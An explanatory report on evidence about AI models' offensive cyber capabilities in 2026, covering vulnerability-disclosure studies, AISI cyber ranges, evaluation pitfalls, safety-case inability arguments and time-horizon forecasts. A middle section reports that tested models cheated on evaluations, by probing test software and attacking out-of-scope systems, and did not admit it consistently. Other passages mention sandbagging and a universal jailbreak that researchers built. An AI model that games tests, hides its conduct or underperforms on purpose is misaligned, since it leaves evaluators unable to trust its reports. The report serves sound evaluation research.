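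Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually benefit defenders more than attackers. They point out that people once had the same worries about fuzzers, which did help some attackers but are now an essential defensive tool. But they concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. The experts the National Academies consulted held a similar view, and Glasswing offered a chance to test part of it.

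Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 firms that had access, namely the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from its models, so none of them could join later. He counted the vulnerabilities each firm disclosed per month from October 2025 to September 2026 and estimated an equation that amounts to this:

log(1 + disclosures) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

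The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, such as their size, and the month effect removes changes that affect all firms. β is the additional growth at firms with access. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, an increase of about 120%, since e^0.784 is roughly 2.2. Before the launch, the average firm disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, so this means about 36 more per month. When he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

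Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a test can confirm. This suggests that the searches went well beyond memory errors, which are the easiest to confirm.

The size of the effect is less certain. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Mosk had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the shorter period, since the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months. But Chinese firms were also barred from Anthropic's other models and could not use OpenAI's, so some of the increase relative to them may be due to newer public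 models rather than Mythos Preview.

The record of who found the flaws supports the same conclusion. Published finds by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the best evidence that access mattered. But this increase accounts for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of them may have worked for other organizations with access, but many were probably using public AI tools.

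Established outside researchers changed where they looked. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month. If this pattern holds, firms without early access also receive some of its benefit.

Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed. For flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. This seems to contradict the complaints from open-source maintainers, but the firms he studied are among the world's richest, and his data cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms disclosed a total of about 470 additional flaws a month. At that pace, working through the 10,000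 serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners found in the first weeks would take 21 months, though those came from a larger group. The delay may be in a part of the process that public records don't show.

He also looked at whether attackers used the new flaws. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, but the number exploited didn't change. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed roughly 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures doubled and attackers exploited the same number, the share would drop to 0.9%.

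Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive and attributes it to this dilution. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of exploited zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not by September. It may be too early to tell, since attackers had probably developed most of those exploits before April. The numbers are also so small that he can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The study therefore shows that early access helped large firms find more flaws without setting off a wave of attacks, but it does not yet show that anyone suffered fewer attacks.

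### Attack and repair with the same tools

Glasswing gave defenders a model that attackers did not have. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), by Heldt, Turk and colleagues, tests what happens when both sides have the same tools. The researchers gave AI agents the same flaws to exploit and to repair in five pieces of software. No solutions had been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had three hours per task, and the researchers wrote fixed tests that scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair also had to keep the software working.

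Averaged over seven systems, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five cases (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). Attack scores were higher in the other three, where the repair scores were 0, 0 and 0.08. Among individual models, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 on attack and 0.23 on repair. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, scored 0.59 on attack, almost as high as Opus 5.

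These averages come from a handful of flaws that the researchers chose because they knew the software well. Attack and repair also have different criteria for success, so a higher attack score doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have an advantage of that size. In a separate set of cryptography tasks, repair scored higher than attack.

A larger comparison used 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The newer model exploited 40 more flaws but repaired only three more. Both models may have seen some of the solutions in training, since these were public.

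Repair is harder partly because it is difficult to know when a repair is complete. A patch has to stop every variation of the attack without breaking anything else. Heldt and colleagues found that another exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 intervals in which a defending agent had stopped the original one. On the software without published solutions, 9 of 12 repairs that agents reported as complete received less than full marks.

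In another experiment, agents took turns repairing and attacking the same software, and the attacker could read the patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. That figure exaggerates the attacker's skill, because the attacker also won whenever a patch broke the software. The rounds were also not independent, because each continued from the one before, and the researchers reviewed only five in detail. Still, the experiment suggests that AI-written patches cannot yet clear the backlog quickly. They need to be checked, and the maintainers who would do this are already overloaded.

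### From a published fix to an installed one

Even a good patch doesn't protect users until they install it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the time between a patch's publication and its installation the "patch gap". An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that many users haven't patched. Xiao and colleagues argue that N-days can be more dangerous than zero-days because the patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

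Faster exploit writing widens this gap even if users install patches as quickly as before. If a company installs a patch 30 days after publication and an attacker needs 20 days to turn the patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for 10 days. If a model reduces the attacker's work to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. More discoveries also mean more patches to test and install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

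Mosk can see when vendors publish fixes but not when users install them, so his study does not test this stage. Its three-month limit also excludes later attacks. In his data on earlier vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the exploited flaws in Glasswing firms' products were first known to be attacked more than 90 days after publication. For Chinese firms' products, where the exploited flaws are mostly in routers and cameras, half of the first known attacks came more than 175 days after publication.

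The head start may also be short. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that two leading Chinese models perform about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. Large vendors can find and fix many flaws in that time, but a router that nobody updates will still be vulnerable when attackers have a similar model. Carlini and colleagues base their long-term optimism largely on developers using models to remove flaws before shipping new code. That would avoid the patch gap for future software, but it wouldn't protect devices already in use whose owners don't install updates.

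## The UK institute's simulated network attack as a test of models

Most of the early evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic and partners it had chosen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. It has measured the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with short hacking tasks, and more recently with simulated attacks on whole networks. Two years before the Mythos Preview test, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

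### Short tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which people also use to train for security work. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a small simulated system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to get it. A computer can grade the result by checking whether the model got the flag. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking encryption, and working out what a program does without its source code.

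AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the 96 tasks to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

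No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives later AISI figures of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. The suite was also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the suite had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

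AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether models can combine the skills that short tasks test separately, as an intruder must. The larger one, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. Security experts planted vulnerabilities that form a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The agent has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine to reach a protected database.

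The score is the number of steps in this chain that the agent completes. AISI groups the steps into nine milestones, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The steps may not be equally hard, so an agent that completes 16 of them hasn't necessarily done half the work.

The other range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical machinery. The agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the industrial ones.

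In "The Last Ones", the agent starts with a connection to the network but no credentials. AISI tells it to attack and lets it use up to 100 million tokens. Because the agent already has network access, the ranges leave out the work an outside attacker would do to get in. Nobody defends the networks, and they lack the software many companies use to detect and block intruders. The agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes from Mythos Preview's success that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, but does not claim that it could defeat good defences.

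### Range results in 2026

In April 2026, AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, which completed an average of 22 steps of "The Last Ones" and became the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish "The Last Ones". The Decoder reported two completions in ten attempts, based on AISI's first account of the test, but AISI's May update gives three. The update also covers a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. That checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish "Cooling Tower". AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without the release of a new model.

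| Model | "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the success rate | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May figure | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% | 3 of 10 |

In July, AISI published results for two open-weight models from China. GLM-5.2 got about as far in "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it came out. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that an agent may stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long task on track.

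AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 that month. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks.

### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few, so the completion counts are rough estimates of how often each model would succeed in the long run. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, a standard way to find the range of success rates that are compatible with a small number of attempts. For an observed rate p in n attempts, the ends of the interval are

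(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With three successes in ten attempts, p is 0.3 and the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. With six successes, it gives 31% to 83%.

These two intervals overlap considerably, so the range results alone don't show that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than the older one. If both had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" is additional evidence of a real improvement. Whether GPT-5.5 had two or three completions makes no practical difference to how it compares with the April version of Mythos Preview.

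But an attacker needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be about 69%.

The attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that a failure costs the attacker only money. Both are true in a range that AISI resets. In a real network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders, who might then block the next nine. An attacker who doesn't care which organization they breach can reduce that problem by spreading the attempts over ten of them.

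### Why a test can understate ability

A low token limit cuts off attempts that might have succeeded. When AISI compares the time horizons of older and newer models, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per short task and uses a simple scaffold. This keeps the results comparable, but AISI acknowledges that they understate what the newest models can do.

The token limit used to matter less because older models got lost on long tasks, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and the security company Irregular tested much higher limits, and AISI published the results in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. An average attempt with the higher limit cost around $10.

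Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add between five and six points. Gaining another 25 points would require a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens. Testers with a small budget can therefore miss much of a model's ability, but finding the last of it takes a very large number of tokens.

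A low token limit hurts performance most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the attack was beyond all current models.

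Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate on the short tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, since the longest task in the suite as of May takes an expert 12 hours. But the increase is large enough to affect estimates of how fast models are improving, particularly because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

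AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, which is often possible in hacking because an exploit either works or doesn't. On HealthBench, a test of medical tasks, every model reached its best score within its usual token budget, so extra tokens didn't help.

Refusals can also make a capable model look incapable, since a task it declines counts as unsolved. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, but AISI got past this by repeating them a few times. AISI tests closed models in a form the public doesn't get, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and internet access allowed, so that the conditions resemble those a capable human attacker would have.

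Testing a model with its safeguards off is reasonable because safeguards can fail. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions, for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every harmful cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

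Ordinary bugs can also distort the results. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on a great deal of software, and a fault in any part of it can make a solvable task impossible.

### Why a test can overstate ability

Researchers call it contamination when test tasks appear in a model's training data. Irregular keeps its tasks private and avoids overlap with public challenges to make this less likely, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. AISI also keeps its tasks private, which protects against memorized answers but doesn't stop a model from looking for a shortcut during the test.

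In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model means to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the testing software for the answer.

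All five models in the analysis did this without any prompting. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the share of attempts in which AISI's automated monitor detected cheating:

| Model | Attempts with detected cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

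The true rates may be higher because the monitor can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff read the test records before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has raised a published score. If every detected case for Mythos Preview had produced a false success, its overall success rate on those tasks would be 7.8 percentage points too high. But the error could be larger on the hardest tasks if models cheat mainly when legitimate methods fail.

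When AISI asked models about their conduct, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, which makes it harder to correct for. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable record. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, because it decides when to reason in writing. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

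Evaluators may not have time to check each record by hand shortly before a release, and checking doesn't always make the result reliable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

Even a score that cheating and contamination haven't distorted can mislead if people apply it to networks that are better protected than the range. An agent in "The Last Ones" can make repeated, noisy attempts without being stopped, while in a well-defended company the same behaviour might end the attack within minutes. AISI is building new ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

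### A range with decoys and defenders

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already built a test that includes some of these obstacles. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an intrusion into two parts. In the first, the agent gets only the address of a web application and has to find and exploit its flaws. This part uses 15 real applications with 110 vulnerabilities, 36 of which the researchers added. In the second, the agent gets the address of an entry point to a simulated company network and has to take over as many machines as it can.

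The eight networks contain 156 machines, but 113 of them are decoys that lead nowhere. Some networks have antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services that reveal an intruder who accesses them. In others, a defending AI agent responds to suspicious activity. Some machines restart periodically, so an intruder who hasn't prepared for this loses access.

Liu and colleagues tested six models. GPT-5.5 did best in both parts, averaging a success rate of 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% in the networks. Opus 4.7 scored 14.6% and 15.0%. The second figure leaves out 12 attempts that ended because the model refused to continue.

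Results varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, found 28.2% of the web vulnerabilities at least once in three attempts, compared with 16.1% in an average attempt. A single attempt would therefore have considerably understated how many it could find.

The researchers also repeated the tests with hints. When they told the agents which pages of a web application were vulnerable, most scores rose substantially. Telling them the type of flaw as well made less difference. The agents mainly struggled to find the right place to look. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those that were six away. With the most detailed hints, it scored 33.0% on the web applications and 46.3% in the networks.

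Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on machines that had no weaknesses. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the credentials that would have taken them further. PentestGPT-V2, a specialized hacking agent, failed at the same point. Agents could sometimes get past antivirus software after it had removed their files, but they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. A human defender might have stopped them then.

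GPT-5.5 looks weaker here than in "The Last Ones", where it averaged around 22 of 32 steps. The defences and decoys may explain part of the gap, but the tests differ in other ways too. Liu and colleagues limited each network attempt to 500 actions and two hours, and they acknowledge that higher limits or better tools might raise the scores. They also didn't test Mythos Preview. Measuring how much the defences matter would require running the same agents in the same network with the defences on and off.

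Liu and colleagues published their ranges and testing software, so anyone can repeat their work and look for errors. But developers may now train future models on that material, deliberately or not, and scores could rise for that reason alone. AISI kept its ranges private, which makes them less exposed to this problem, but outsiders have to rely on AISI's account of what the steps involve and how hard they are.

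### What a failed test can prove

Completing a range without cheating shows that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a 10% success rate will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and even one with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of failing all ten attempts. More attempts would narrow this uncertainty, but they wouldn't show whether the model failed because the scaffold was poor or the token budget too small.

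Developers still rely on a model's failures on tests whenever they argue that it is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such an argument has to establish. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Regulators and engineers use safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy. The template is built on an inability argument, which is an argument that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards.

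The argument begins with a description of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers should cover at least the easiest attacks that would cause unacceptable harm, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

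The testers then choose short tasks to represent the attack and measure how well people at different skill levels perform on them without the model. If the non-expert with the model still scores below a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer can argue that the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. The developer also has to test the model as an agent, since an attacker could build a scaffold that achieves more than a conversation would.

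This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Goemans and colleagues call the reasons an assumption might be false "defeaters". The tasks may not represent real attacks, or a developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly on. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. An intelligence agency may be able to train the model further on secret vulnerability data that the testers do not have.

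The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can look for this by training the model on examples of successful solutions, which should bring out abilities it has been hiding. That can fail if the examples are poor or the model doesn't learn from them. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. They recommend setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, to allow for abilities that testing misses for any reason.

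Doubts about the individual assumptions add up. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If an argument needed five independent claims and each was 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 77%.

No test can rule out a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release and on the developer's ability to withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. Developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model, and withdrawing an open-weight model is impossible.

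Every leading model has been able to solve all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder, so developers of these models can no longer cite failure on such tasks as evidence of safety. They could still argue that their models can't defeat a well-defended network, but tests of that ability are only beginning to appear.

AISI anticipated this problem in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which warns that confidence in such an argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the test then matter more. The developer would need to show that its safeguards prevent misuse. That argument still includes a claim about inability, for example that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

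The "Cooling Tower" range shows that a single failure may prove little. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint had finished the range by May.

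## How forecasts of cyber capability were made and missed

Safeguards, software repairs and new laws take months or years to prepare, so developers and governments want to know when later models will succeed at tasks that today's models fail. The usual method is to measure how long a task the best models can complete, track that length across successive models, and extend the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks, and in February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

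### Measuring a time horizon

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits the method to METR, which uses it for software tasks. The testers first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. AISI timed experts on over a third of its short hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model then attempts every task, usually several times. Models generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the testers fit a curve to this decline:

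P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of t because ten extra minutes make a big difference to a five-minute task and almost none to a ten-hour one.

Finally, the testers choose a success rate and read the task length off the curve. For 80%, b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the time horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/b). A hypothetical model with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.7 would have an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes. If b stays the same from one model to the next, the 50% and 80% horizons take the same time to double. AISI's November estimate of the doubling time was 8 months for both.

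In its mid-2026 analysis of token budgets, AISI describes its own version as a "penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". "Token-censored" means that the token limit ended some attempts before anyone knew whether they would have succeeded. The penalty discourages the extreme curves that an ordinary fit tends to produce when a model solves nearly everything.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. This means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks similar to AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time. A model with a longer horizon can still be worse at some tasks. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

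### From one model to a trend

Once testers have horizons for several generations of models, they can fit a trend:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In a year, the horizon becomes 2.8 times as long if d is 8 months and 5.9 times as long if d is 4.7 months.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of growth, based on how errors add up over a long task. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of finishing n steps without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the longest task a model can complete with success rate q, its horizon, has about ln(1/q)/ε steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, so at an 80% success rate, cutting errors from 1% to 0.5% raises it from about 22 steps to about 45. If the error rate falls by the same proportion every few months, the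 horizon grows exponentially.

The same reasoning shows how a model could suddenly improve faster than the trend. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its steps but repairs half of them. Its effective error rate is 1%, which allows 22 steps. If a new model makes just as many mistakes but repairs 90% of them, its effective error rate is 0.2%, which allows about 111 steps. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that fivefold increase would take almost 11 months. These numbers are only illustrative, but poor recovery from simple errors was one of the main weaknesses that Bengio and colleagues described in February 2026.

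A trend can also slow if whatever drives it runs out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons (plausible range 31–71%) and greater computing power for the rest. A forecaster who extends the curve assumes that both will keep improving at about the same rate as before.

### How AISI's estimate changed

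According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called 8 months an "estimated upper bound" on the doubling time over this period, so growth may have been faster.

The February estimate of 4.7 months starts in late 2024, with the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both estimates can be right, because slow growth in 2023 and fast growth in 2025 would average out to something in between. The revision may mean that AISI could now measure a speedup from a year earlier, rather than that progress sped up between November and February.

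AISI also checked whether the February figure depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on past data, but it can't show whether later models will follow the trend. In May, AISI reported that the next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. It could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

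Strictly speaking, AISI had not made a forecast. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tells readers not to treat it as one, and the May post says the fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But AISI also says it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, which requires them to assume something about the future. Anyone who used either doubling time to plan for 2026 would have expected weaker models than the ones that arrived.

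### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, or about 5.5 doublings. At one doubling every 8 months, models would reach a 12-hour horizon in 44 months, around May 2029. At one every 4.7 months, they would reach it in 26 months, around November 2027. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

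This comparison makes the miss look larger than it probably was. Solving six long tasks is not the same as having an 80% horizon of 12 hours, since the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the whole suite. In its later analysis, AISI put the horizon of the best models at roughly two hours with the same token limit. If that figure includes Mythos Preview, the model must have failed enough of the shorter tasks to pull its curve down. Two hours is still well ahead of both trends:

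| From Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to | Doublings | Time needed at d = 8 | Time needed at d = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.9 | 23 months | 14 months |
| 12 hours | 5.5 | 44 months | 26 months |

The forecast also depends on the starting point. AISI fits each trend to several AI models, and any one model can lie above or below the curve. If the curve stood at 32 minutes in September 2025, rather than Sonnet 4.5's 16, the wait would be one doubling time shorter. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would reach the two-hour mark in about 9 months and the 12-hour mark in about 21 months.

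Mythos Preview arrived a few months to more than three years early, depending on these choices. AISI's own conclusion is more reliable because it compares the new models with the fitted trend rather than with one earlier model. But AISI doesn't give a precise error in months, and one can't be calculated from the suite.

### The limits of the test suite

A perfect score on the six tasks of eight hours or more is weak evidence that a model's 80% horizon is longer than eight hours. A model that could solve exactly 80% of all such tasks would have a 26% chance of solving all six if they were chosen at random (0.8⁶). Repeated attempts add little evidence because they test the same six tasks.

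AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks. If experts overestimate the length of every task by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, but if they overestimate only the long ones, progress looks faster than it is. Listing a six-hour task at 12 hours would put the trend off by one doubling, which is 4.7 months on the February estimate.

The token limit has the opposite effect. AISI reported that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A doubling time of 4.7 months at the lower limit would be about 2.9 months at the higher one.

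Yet AISI can't just remove the limit, because without it the best models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. Fitting the curve requires some failures to show where the success rate begins to drop. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. For the same reason, *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that answer without written reasoning, leaves out any benchmark on which a model gets every question right.

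Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Experts have to spend days on each one, and AISI estimates an agent needs billions of tokens for work that takes a person a week. AISI is therefore working on ways to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget. It also wants to report results at several budgets, so readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test ended.

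### Other estimates of the doubling time

In June 2025, Sean Peters, a software engineer moving into AI safety research, measured AI models' time horizons on five public cyber benchmarks. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people six minutes, and this horizon was doubling about every five months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the study's weaknesses. Each model had only one attempt per task, most of the human completion times were AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks were capture-the-flag challenges.

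Peters explains on the grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering* that the work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit. Lyptus repeated the study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours.

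If Lyptus's newer trend is right, most of the apparent jump from six minutes to three hours came from better measurement. Growth of that size takes 4.9 doublings, or about two years at Peters's rate, but it apparently happened in about eight months. Lyptus's trend implies that models already had a horizon of about 70 minutes in mid-2025, which agrees with AISI's figure of over an hour and is more than ten times what Peters had measured. AISI's comparison is less exposed to this measurement problem because Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview took the same test suite under the same token limit.

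Estimates of the doubling time agree much more closely than estimates of the horizon itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports METR's doubling times for software tasks as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161).

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Cyber | 50% | Up to June 2025 | About 5 months |
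| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Cyber | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
| METR | Software | 50% | From 2023 | 4.3 months |

AISI, Lyptus and METR all find faster growth in the more recent period. This is good evidence that progress sped up, although the three estimates aren't fully independent because they use the same method and many of the same models.

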